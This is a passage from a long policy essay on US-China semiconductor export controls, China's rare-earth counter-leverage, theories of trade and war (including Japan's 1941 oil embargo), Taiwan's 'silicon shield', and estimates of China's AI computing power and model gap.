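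Withholding technology suited this demand because Beijing could meet it within days and Washington could see whether the magnets arrived. Neither government had to abandon a major aim. Washington could also reverse the software ban with little lasting effect, because five weeks without new licences gave Chinese firms little time to build a substitute.

The United States may have given up more than its software restrictions, however. Rhodium Group notes that on 13 July, the day before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's competition regulator conditionally approved Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, another American software company. It suspects that Beijing approved the merger in return for American restraint on design software. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the H20 decision to magnets, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate after the London talks that there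 would be no exchange of chips for rare earths. If Lutnick was right, Washington lifted a chip ban that it had imposed in April, before it restricted the software, to recover magnet supplies that China had also been providing until April.

### Counter-leverage

Counter-leverage is the target's ability to answer a cutoff by withholding something the sender needs. China had little in the ZTE case because it was not yet prepared to restrict rare earths in response. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo traces China's licensing system to 2022 and argues that American chip controls pushed Beijing to build it. He expects the system to constrain American policy towards China for a decade.

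China's threat also works faster. A car factory uses magnets every day and may keep only a few weeks' supply, so a cutoff can soon stop production, but the chip buyer in the earlier example was only 25% short a year after its supply stopped. In a two-month dispute, China can therefore cause visible damage before an American chip cutoff has much effect. Over several years, the United States could gain the advantage if it found other sources of magnets before China learned to make comparable chips.

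Fear of Chinese retaliation makes an American cutoff less likely, but its effect on deterrence depends on which cutoffs it prevents. In the starting case, China expects a 70% chance of a cutoff if it attacks Taiwan and a 30% chance if it does not, a difference of 40 percentage points. If Washington hesitated even after an attack because it feared losing its supply of magnets, and the 70% fell to 50%, the difference would halve to 20 points. But Washington might accept the damage in a grave crisis and avoid it in ordinary trade disputes. If only the 30% fell, to 10%, the difference would rise to 60 points. China's ability to retaliate could then make the threat to stop chip sales more useful against an attack, because unprovoked cutoffs would be rarer.

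That outcome depends on the United States being able to do without Chinese supplies in a war. Triolo writes that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, and that a replacement for Chinese supply is still years away. He also thinks China will probably never license exports for American military use. So the Pentagon has to find substitutes whatever Washington does about chips, and a Chinese threat to cut supplies over chips mainly concerns civilian industry.

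### Controls meant to last and controls meant to be traded

Rhodium Group's distinction between foundational and transactional controls matters most during such bargaining. A tradable control has to be painful to the rival, easy to reverse, and safe to give up. Controls on design software met these conditions reasonably well for a few weeks. Controls on chipmaking machines don't meet them, because machines sold during a truce would keep producing chips after it ended.

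A government cannot easily keep the two kinds separate once bargaining begins. If China can get one control removed by restricting rare earths, it has a reason to try the same method on others. Rhodium Group observed in July 2025 that the H20 decision departed from what Biden's officials had always told Beijing, which was that technology controls were not open to negotiation. Beijing could now test which other controls Washington would trade away.

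Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, warned in a letter to Lutnick that reversing the H20 ban would weaken export controls generally, make American resolve look doubtful and encourage China to demand more. The group added that any of the 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips might do the same. Pottinger and other national security specialists also signed the letter.

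Later events partly fit the warning. In September 2025 the Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Fortune (2025) reported that when Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, Beijing agreed to hold back its new controls for a year and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk told the Washington Examiner that Xi had shown he could use rare earths to "extort changes in U.S. policy". But China's October measures also responded to a new American restriction, so success in July was not their only possible cause.

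Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security gave a milder account of the truce in The Star's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025), saying that the two sides were only undoing measures they had taken against each other since Trump returned to office. On that view, Washington gave up a new control and kept the older ones on chips and chipmaking machines. Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200 five weeks later, but Beijing then kept most of those chips out, which casts doubt on the idea that China had fought for them.

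Removing a control as promised can also strengthen a later threat. In July 2025, China had reason to believe that easing its limits on rare-earth exports would end the US restrictions on design software, and it did. If Washington had kept those restrictions anyway, Beijing would have had less reason to comply the next time. The objection is much stronger for the H20 ban, which officials called a bargaining tool only afterwards. China learned from it that a control presented as a security measure might be negotiable.

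### The truce up to December 2026

Under the Busan truce, China suspended its October 2025 controls until 10 November 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) reports that China also suspended, until 27 November 2026, a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. Because both measures were only suspended, Beijing could still threaten to reimpose them. The White House said China would also issue general licences that effectively removed the April 2025 controls, the South China Morning Post reported, but China could withdraw those licences too.

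Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi meeting (analysis, transcripts, readouts, statements)* compares the arrangement to nuclear deterrence, which stays stable as long as each side can hurt the other. The comparison leaves out how quickly economic threats weaken. A country can escape them by opening mines and magnet factories or developing its own chips, and both countries are trying to. Each therefore has a reason to use its advantage before it fades.

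The truce restrained Washington for a time. Triolo reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of Chinese military companies under pressure from the White House. When Trump visited Beijing later that year, the leaders did not resolve the main disputes over technology. The Lowy Institute notes that they did not address American chip controls and that the November deadline for rare earths remained. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes more progress, in particular the start of formal talks about each country's vulnerabilities.

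On 16 November 2026 the United States issued a rule restricting foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In early December, after the meeting, congressional leaders were still moving towards tighter limits on chipmaking machines.

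The rental rule could serve either to deny China computing power or to win concessions from it. If the purpose is denial, Washington should keep the rule even if China restricts rare earths again. But data centres need licences by February, which gives the two governments something specific to bargain over. If Washington relaxes the rule to secure magnet supplies, Chinese companies will regain some computing power, and Beijing will have more reason to answer the next American control by restricting rare earths.

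## Whether cutting a rival off makes war more likely

Cutting off a rival can bring on a war instead of preventing one. Japan responded to an American oil embargo in 1941 by attacking Pearl Harbor, whereas China restricted rare earth exports in response to American export controls in 2025. The danger depends largely on what the target expects to happen if it stays at peace.

### Trade expectations

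Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals argue that trading states have a reason to avoid fighting because they would lose the trade. Realists argue that a dependent state is insecure and tempted to seize what it needs. Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that either can be right, depending on whether the dependent state expects trade to continue. If it does, it prefers peace, because trade will make it stronger. If it expects supplies to end, it may fight to secure them, even if it is importing plenty today.

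Copeland illustrates dependence with a country whose economy would be worth 100 without trade. Trade raises this to 110 but also leads the country to specialise, so a cutoff would reduce it to 85. Its dependence is 25, the 10 it gained from trade plus the 15 it would lose in adjusting.

Let *c* be the country's estimate of the chance that trade will continue. Its economy at peace is then worth 85 + 25*c* on average. Suppose a war to seize the missing supplies would leave it with 95 after all costs. At *c* = 0.8, peace is worth 105 and the country has no reason to fight. At *c* = 0.2, peace is worth 90, so war looks better, even though the country's current trade is the same in both cases.

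The earlier inequality showed that a threatened cutoff deters little if the rival expects to be cut off anyway. In Copeland's theory, this expectation can also be a reason to attack, because conquest is more valuable when it replaces supplies the rival would otherwise lose.

Reviewers debated the theory in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). One reviewer, Patrick Shea, pointed out that the country in the example could gradually return to 100 by making its own goods again. Copeland replied that this would be little comfort if its neighbours had meanwhile grown to 115 or 130. In his theory, leaders worry more about their country's position relative to others than about its wealth.

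### Fighting now to avoid being weaker later

A preventive war is a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100 today but will have only a 40% chance in five years. If fighting would cause it losses worth 15, attacking now is worth 60 − 15 = 45. If it waits, it can expect a settlement that reflects its weaker position, worth about 40, so it does better by attacking. If the losses would be 25, it does better by waiting. In this simplified case, the state attacks only if its expected decline, here 20, is greater than its losses from fighting.

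The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but the promise would be hard to believe because nothing would force the state to keep it.

Selling technology to a declining rival could slow its decline and weaken its motive for attacking. But Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, objects that this only moves the problem, because if both states can see that trade will favour one of them, the other will dislike the trade. In the roundtable, Richard Maass similarly asks why a rational state would let a rival gain strength in return for leverage, when that strength will help the rival resist pressure later. *Microchips and sneakers*, a statistical study of trade and conflict, finds support for this concern and argues that trade's pacifying effect can fade as the weaker partner becomes better able to exploit what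 it gains.

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991, and reported that 86.7% of them supported his theory. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, objects that Copeland gives no clear rules for choosing the cases and treats some of them in a few sentences. The sample also leaves out great powers that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, so it cannot show how often a state that expects a cutoff goes to war.

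Gartzke also doubts that trade is usually large enough to matter. He finds that since the Second World War, losing their trade with each other would have greatly changed the cost of a war for less than 4% of pairs of countries. A small import can still be vital if an army or navy cannot operate without it, as was the case with Japan's oil.

### Japan's oil, 1940–41

Japan produced about 7% of the oil it used. It bought about 80% from the United States and most of the rest from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, so the United States was supplying oil for a war it opposed.

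In July 1940 the United States restricted exports of aviation fuel rated at 87 octane or higher. Octane measures how well a fuel resists igniting too early in an engine, and high-performance aircraft need a high rating. The United States still allowed exports of lower grades, and Japan bought more gasoline rated just below the limit, which its aircraft could use. Similarly, Nvidia later designed the H800 chip to fall just outside the first American chip rules.

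President Franklin Roosevelt explained the policy publicly on 24 July 1941, saying that Japan would probably have attacked the Dutch East Indies a year earlier if the United States had cut off the oil. Continued sales may well have postponed that attack. But they did not make Japan more restrained. It used the time to build up its fuel stocks, and in September 1940 it allied itself with Germany and Italy.

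In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could threaten the Dutch oilfields. The United States froze Japan's assets on 26 July, so Japan needed American permission to pay for imports. Officials had planned to let some oil through, but those in charge of the frozen funds did not release the money, so shipments stopped. Britain and the Dutch authorities imposed similar restrictions. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo, but he left it in place.

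Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor a few days later that Japan had enough oil for two years, or for 18 months if it went to war. Planners could therefore calculate how much oil Japan would use up while it waited. A two-year supply would have shrunk by nearly a fifth over the 19 weeks between the freeze and Pearl Harbor. When war began, Japan had about 43 million barrels.

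Japan had another reason to hurry besides oil. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American one in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. They would have faced that decline even if oil imports had continued.

Copeland believes that the embargo drove Japan into a war with the United States that its leaders would have preferred to avoid. Shea objects that if expectations caused the war, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, when it could see the danger coming. Copeland answers that governments try to restore trade before they fight over it. Japan tried three times in 1941 to get the sanctions relaxed through diplomacy, and moved firmly towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not give way.

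But Copeland also accepts that Japan was determined to attack someone, either the Soviet Union to the north or the European and American territories to the south. He argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. A Japanese attack would have split Soviet forces when they were most needed against Hitler. Shea notes that Japan became less aggressive towards the Soviet Union after the embargo and returned to negotiations. The embargo may therefore have helped prevent a war between Japan and the Soviet Union while provoking one in the Pacific.

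Japan's leaders could also have backed down. Washington wanted them to withdraw from China and Indochina, which would have meant giving up what Japan had gained in four years of fighting. Fordham observes that assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with unusually uncompromising leaders, who were willing to risk a war that many of them expected to lose. Different leaders might have accepted the American terms.

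On balance, the embargo better explains the timing and target of Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 than Japan's willingness to fight another great power. Japan's ambitions in Asia predated the embargo, which gave its leaders a deadline for choosing between those ambitions and peace.

A chip cutoff would not set China the same kind of deadline that the oil embargo set Japan, because chips keep working for years after they are bought, while oil is used up. Japan could also hope to replace American oil by capturing wells in the Dutch East Indies, but China could not easily run captured chip plants. The forecast that Japan's fleet would fall behind is a closer parallel, because China might fear falling behind an opponent with better AI.

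### The silicon shield

Pham and Scholten think conquering Taiwan is unattractive because its chip plants depend on foreign suppliers, which in turn depend on others, as ASML does on German makers of lasers and optics. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese supplies, China would have good reason to seize its plants, as Japan had good reason to seize oilfields. Pham and Scholten think the popular idea of a "silicon shield", that the chip industry protects Taiwan because both China and the United States would suffer if a war destroyed it, overlooks this dependence on foreign suppliers.

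If China captured Taiwan's chip plants, foreign suppliers could stop supporting them, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. Disabling the machines would leave China with idle factories even after a successful invasion. Unlike peacetime export controls, this would not weaken China before an attack.

Pham and Scholten tested their theory in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), using qualitative comparative analysis to study whether international crises escalated. In the basic form of this method, researchers record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that regularly accompany the outcome. They conclude that complex supply chains, on the whole, promote peace, and they use semiconductors and the relations between China, Taiwan and the United States to illustrate how this might work.

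The method can account for several causes at once, but it cannot prove that supply chains kept the peace. Countries that already get along may be more willing to build factories that depend on each other, a problem Gartzke also raises about research on ordinary trade. Starting with crises also leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises, which could make trade's effect look smaller than it is. Few past crises involved anything as concentrated as advanced chipmaking, so the findings may not apply to Taiwan.

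The theory also covers only one motive for invading Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and would want it even if it had no chip plants. Making the plants useless to a conqueror removes a possible reward for invading but leaves the main one.

In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris went further and proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that even a quick victory would leave China without its supply of advanced chips. This threat would not depend on Washington's willingness to maintain a cutoff for years, but carrying it out would require Taiwan to destroy its own most valuable industry when surrender might save it. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but it could also destroy the plants by mistake.

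The threat also depends on China preferring to have the plants intact. McKinney argues that peacetime bans reduce what China would lose if the plants were destroyed. If the bans go far enough, China might even see the destruction as an advantage, because the United States would lose more.

### An American lead and the temptation to attack

Ben Thompson of Stratechery fears that chip bans could make war more likely. He argues that China has had good reason to wait in the dispute over Taiwan, because its manufacturing and military strength have grown relative to those of its opponents. If the United States were about to gain decisive military AI while China was cut off from the necessary chips, waiting would become dangerous for China, and it would have a motive for preventive war.

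In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Ben Thompson argues that if only the United States had decisive AI, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. China would not need to invade Taiwan to do this, because its missiles could destroy the plants on which American AI depends. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but as of early 2026 it had to send them back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Thompson was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

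Suppose that while Chinese companies can buy freely from the plants, Beijing would count their destruction as a loss of 100 to China and value the damage to the United States at 50. Destroying the plants would leave China 50 worse off. If controls cut China's own loss to 30, destroying the plants would leave it 20 better off, before counting the costs of war. These figures are invented, but they show how controls could give Beijing a reason to destroy plants it would otherwise want intact.

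However, a war would do enormous damage, and China would benefit only slowly, because American data centres would keep the chips they already had and any AI system that already gave the United States a decisive advantage would keep running. China would therefore have to strike before it could be sure that the American lead was coming, and risk war with an opponent that might soon have a great advantage.

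Nuclear history is also a reason for caution about predicting an attack. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union did not attack it to escape that disadvantage. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate on the scale that a great power could. Thompson stresses that AI differs in that much of its supply depends on a few vulnerable sites close to the rival. The Soviet Union had no comparable target within easy reach.

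The most prominent work on preventive attacks over AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is more hopeful. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, probably starting with cyberattacks, and might eventually strike data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage any state from racing for a monopoly.

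The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can tell how close the other is to an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage. Each side must also believe that sabotage would stop the project, which it might not if the developer kept copies of the model in several places. A state that misjudged either point might attack a project that posed no immediate threat, or wait until it was too late. A strike on TSMC would be an especially clumsy form of sabotage because it would also cut off the supply of chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers around the world.

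### How much chips matter to a decision for war

Jordan Schneider, host of the China policy podcast ChinaTalk, doubts that chips would weigh heavily in a Chinese leader's thinking about Taiwan. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, he ranked them "about the 12th thing" such a leader would consider. He expected the reliability of China's armed forces, politics in Beijing and Taipei, and the willingness of the United States and Japan to fight to matter much more. He also thought Chinese companies would work around restrictions, as DeepSeek had done. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, accepted Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

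Schneider also argued that a large American lead could make war less likely. If AI gave American and Taiwanese forces a clear advantage, Beijing might conclude that it could not win. Thompson and Schneider can both be right about different periods. An established lead would deter China, but China might be tempted to attack while the lead was still growing, when it could still hope to win but expected its chances to fall. In the preventive-war example, the state had a 60% chance of winning today. If that chance had already fallen to 20%, attacking would be worth only 5, and the state would have little reason to fight unless it expected to do even worse by waiting.

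Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said on the same podcast that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into smartphones and personal computers. Heim added that most Chinese companies could still have TSMC make anything except AI chips. A ban on AI chips therefore leaves much of China's dependence on Taiwan in place, and with it much of the silicon shield. In the invented example above, China's loss might fall from 100 to 80 instead of to 30, and destroying the plants would still leave China worse off.

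Miller also noted that SMIC was using much of its scarce 7nm capacity for smartphone chips. A government convinced that AI will decide the future would be unlikely to allow that. This evidence is more than a year old, and Huawei's AI chip production has nearly doubled since then, so Beijing may now take AI more seriously.

China's leaders must also consider whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and American dependence on Taiwan and on China affects that in opposite ways. Pham and Scholten warn that if the United States made enough chips at home, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan, so they prefer to spread production among allies. Dependence on China gives the United States a reason to stay out, because it makes war more expensive. ESSEC Business School's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes a model by Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu in which an aggressor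 bets that a defender whose economy is closely tied to its own will accept a bad compromise to avoid these costs. Reducing trade beforehand makes the defender more likely to resist, so it can strengthen deterrence even though it makes both countries poorer.

Their model applies to rare earths better than to chips. The United States can do without the revenue from selling H200s, but losing Chinese magnets would damage its industry. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) likewise treats the vulnerabilities trade creates as a reason for narrow efforts to build backup supplies. Replacing Chinese magnets would add credibility to an American threat to resist, without taking any chips away from China.

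Grinberg (2026), in *The paradox of wartime commerce*, questions the assumption that trade stops when countries go to war. If China expected some of its trade to survive a war over Taiwan, the economic cost would deter it less. Trade in AI chips would be unlikely to continue, because the chips have military uses and the war would endanger the plants that make them. Grinberg's argument matters more for ordinary goods, which make up most of the trade China could lose.

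Beijing's recent behaviour does not suggest that a shortage of American chips is pushing it towards war. A government desperate for computing power would be unlikely to leave H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing seems to fear dependence on American supplies more than the delay caused by refusing them, as Copeland's theory predicts for a state that expects those supplies to end. That could change if Chinese leaders saw American AI transforming the military balance. Selling them chips would then ease their fear of falling behind only if the chips narrowed the gap, and the United States would have to accept a stronger China.

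## How access speeds a rival's AI development

How much American chips would strengthen China depends on what Chinese developers could do with them that they cannot do already.

A developer with more chips can train a larger model or train on more text. Training takes about six calculations per model weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 18 days, while 1,000 would need almost six months.

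Researchers also test their ideas in small training runs before a large one, so a shortage of chips limits how many ideas they can try. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this limit makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers now working in America.

Models increasingly produce their own training data. In one common method, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This is part of post-training, which refines a model after pre-training on a large body of text. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share will fall from 67% to 7%.

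A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a finished model. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the service was so slow that the company joked about it in public. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage helps explain why Chinese companies give their models away. Anyone with chips can then run the models, even if the developer has too few.

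### Why reasoning raised the value of memory

A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory again. If those weights fill 40 gigabytes, a chip with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth can write at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates.

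A chip that serves many users together can read the model's weights once for all of them, but it must also read stored data on each user's text, which grows as the text gets longer. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, so they spend much more of their time in the second stage, when the model generates text.

The H20 became more valuable after Nvidia designed it. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that the chip has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but more memory bandwidth, because it carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of five. He added that models now generate tokens to train their successors. Washington considered the H20 safe because it was poor at training, but the chip could contribute to training by generating those tokens.

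### A million H20s against Huawei's output

In August 2025 President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that Huawei already made a similar chip. American officials estimated Huawei's output for the year at 200,000 chips, while forecasters expected Nvidia to sell China a million H20s.

At 16-bit precision, the H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second and Huawei's 910C about 780 trillion, so one 910C has the processing power of 5.3 H20s. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the 910C at 76% of an H100 and Heim puts the H20 at one-seventh, which gives the same ratio.

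A million H20s would perform 148 million trillion operations a second, about as many as 200,000 910Cs, which would perform 156 million trillion. The H20s would have far more memory bandwidth, at 4 million terabytes a second in total (4.0 per chip) compared with 640,000 for the 910Cs (3.2 per chip). Adding the H20s to the chips China got from Huawei that year would have about doubled their total processing power and multiplied their memory bandwidth by seven.

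If Huawei instead made 800,000 chips that year, as Epoch AI later estimated, and all of them were 910Cs, the H20s would have had a quarter of the 910Cs' combined processing power and about 1.6 times their combined bandwidth. The sale would still have been large, but it would not have far exceeded Huawei's own output.

The table repeats the exercise for the H200 and for Huawei's 2026 output. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100 and doesn't account for memory. The 2026 bandwidth figure is based on each chip's specified bandwidth multiplied by the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make.

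| Chips | Processing power (H100-equivalents) | Memory bandwidth (million terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 4.0 |
| 200,000 910Cs (official 2025 figure) | 150,000 | 0.6 |
| 800,000 910Cs (Epoch AI's 2025 total) | 610,000 | 2.6 |
| 1 million H200s | 1,000,000 | 4.8 |
| Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 | 880,000 | 3.9 |

A million H200s would add more to China's computing power than everything Huawei makes in 2026. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations found that selling three million would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

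Many of Huawei's 2026 chips are weaker than the 910C. The new Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processor smaller because too many of the large ones SMIC makes are defective. Half of the year's chips also use slower memory (1.6 terabytes a second) because China cannot make enough of the better kind.

Huawei's next generation of chips should be twice as powerful, matching the H200. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that Huawei now promises the training version in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The H200's only advantage over Huawei's chip may then be that Nvidia can supply many more of them.

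Selling chips to China can also leave fewer for American buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection to H20 sales in 2025, pointing out that the H20 uses many of the same parts and factories as Nvidia's best chips. If memory were the only limit on production, the six million memory stacks in a million H20s would have been enough for 1.2 million H100s, so the United States would have given up eight times as much processing power as China gained. In practice, other parts run short too, and selling chips already in a warehouse takes nothing away from American buyers.

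### The gap in computing power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has the processing power of 81,000 H100s, and projects that this will reach 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site's present capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

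Jensen Huang has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China cannot make enough AI chips to do this, and Horinger supports that reply. Because Nvidia's latest chips do more work for the same electricity, a Chinese site would need about 2.5 times the power of an American one to match it, but China could supply that power more easily than the chips.

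Huawei is good at connecting chips and plans to ship systems that link 8,192 of them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire says that American officials always assumed Huawei could combine its chips without losing any performance. They still expected China to fall short, because a 15,000-chip system is of little use if Huawei can build only four such systems.

National totals are less certain. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, puts the American advantage at 16 to one. The institute's figure is for computing used to train AI, whereas Epoch AI counts chips by the country they end up in, regardless of use.

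The institute estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier in 2026, ChinaTalk estimated about 2.7 million by counting chips. A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated 2.8 million by adding up the computing work Chinese companies do. The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second article found a need for only 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumed that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The estimate would have been 5.6 million if it had assumed 10%, and 1.9 million if it had assumed 30%.

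CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national computing totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only one company with enough chips to match the best American models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so China could in principle equip one such company by taking chips from all the others. It has not done so, and it divided the few H200s it allowed in among several companies.

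### The gap in models

China is much closer to America in the performance of its AI models than in computing power. Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one index, finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models may have widened in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on one widely used index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. It cites an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months. The index's operator had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the difference in scores comes from the new tests.

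Other measures make the gap look small. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 in a ranking based on users' preferences. Under the usual formula for such rankings, a 39-point lead means users prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Users asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that is plain in hard tests of programming or science. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and the advanced democracies as equal in AI models, but the democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

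All these comparisons use released models, so they miss whatever developers keep to themselves.

### Where China's computing power comes from

Legal purchases, smuggling and renting have each contributed, and a change in American sales policy would affect each differently.

China legally imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban of April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that excludes memory. About seven H20s make one H100-equivalent, so China received roughly 1.5 million chips. Their combined memory bandwidth is one and a half times that of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Because memory bandwidth is especially important for running models, legal sales have helped China with that far more than with large training runs.

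Smugglers brought in about three times as much processing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based the estimate on evidence about chips that left legitimate supply chains and the dealers who resell them in China. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

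A legal sale that replaces a smuggled chip adds nothing to China's computing power and gives Washington a sale it can threaten to stop. There is a little evidence that legal sales do replace smuggled ones, since black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban. But smugglers also offer Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are much better than the H20 or H200, so many of their customers would probably keep buying from them.

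Rented computing matters most for training advanced models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that it makes up about a fifth of China's computing supply but a third of the supply suitable for such training, because the rented chips sit in larger clusters. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, or 15 times the capacity of Horinger. Before the rental rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress expected rented computing to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

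ChinaTalk also modelled the rule's effect and estimated that, by the end of 2028, every tenth of China's rented computing that the rule blocks would delay the growth of China's computing power by a little over a month. The delay depends heavily on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain.

The rule may already be affecting two Chinese companies. Lin Feng, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a report that Zhipu's next model, due in November, could slip into 2027. Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months if it lost all its rented computing. The rule took effect only a week before the report, so it cannot explain much of Zhipu's earlier delay, but it could explain why the company now expects a longer one.

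Chinese AI companies are also limited by money. Heffernan cites a projection that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's four largest technology companies. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told Congress that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power because of both export controls and a lack of capital. Lifting every control would therefore not close the gap with American companies.

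### DeepSeek, efficiency and distillation

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that did well with few chips. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and it reported a training cost of about $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model the new one was based on, and left out the experiments that preceded that run.

DeepSeek's V3 was still a real gain in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, it used about a sixth as much training computing as OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, and the version released in March 2025 scored 137 on Epoch's capabilities index, against GPT-4's 126. But American companies made similar progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used about 40% more computing than V3 and scored 140. A more efficient method helps any company that adopts it, and a company with more chips can do more with it.

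DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, second-tier chips that the first American chip rules still allowed. Its success shows that a capable team can do a great deal with such chips, which is a reason to think that selling more of them would strengthen a rival.

Chinese developers have also learned directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. Moonshot denies that it improved Kimi K3 this way. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that America's 16-to-1 advantage in computing power for training should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

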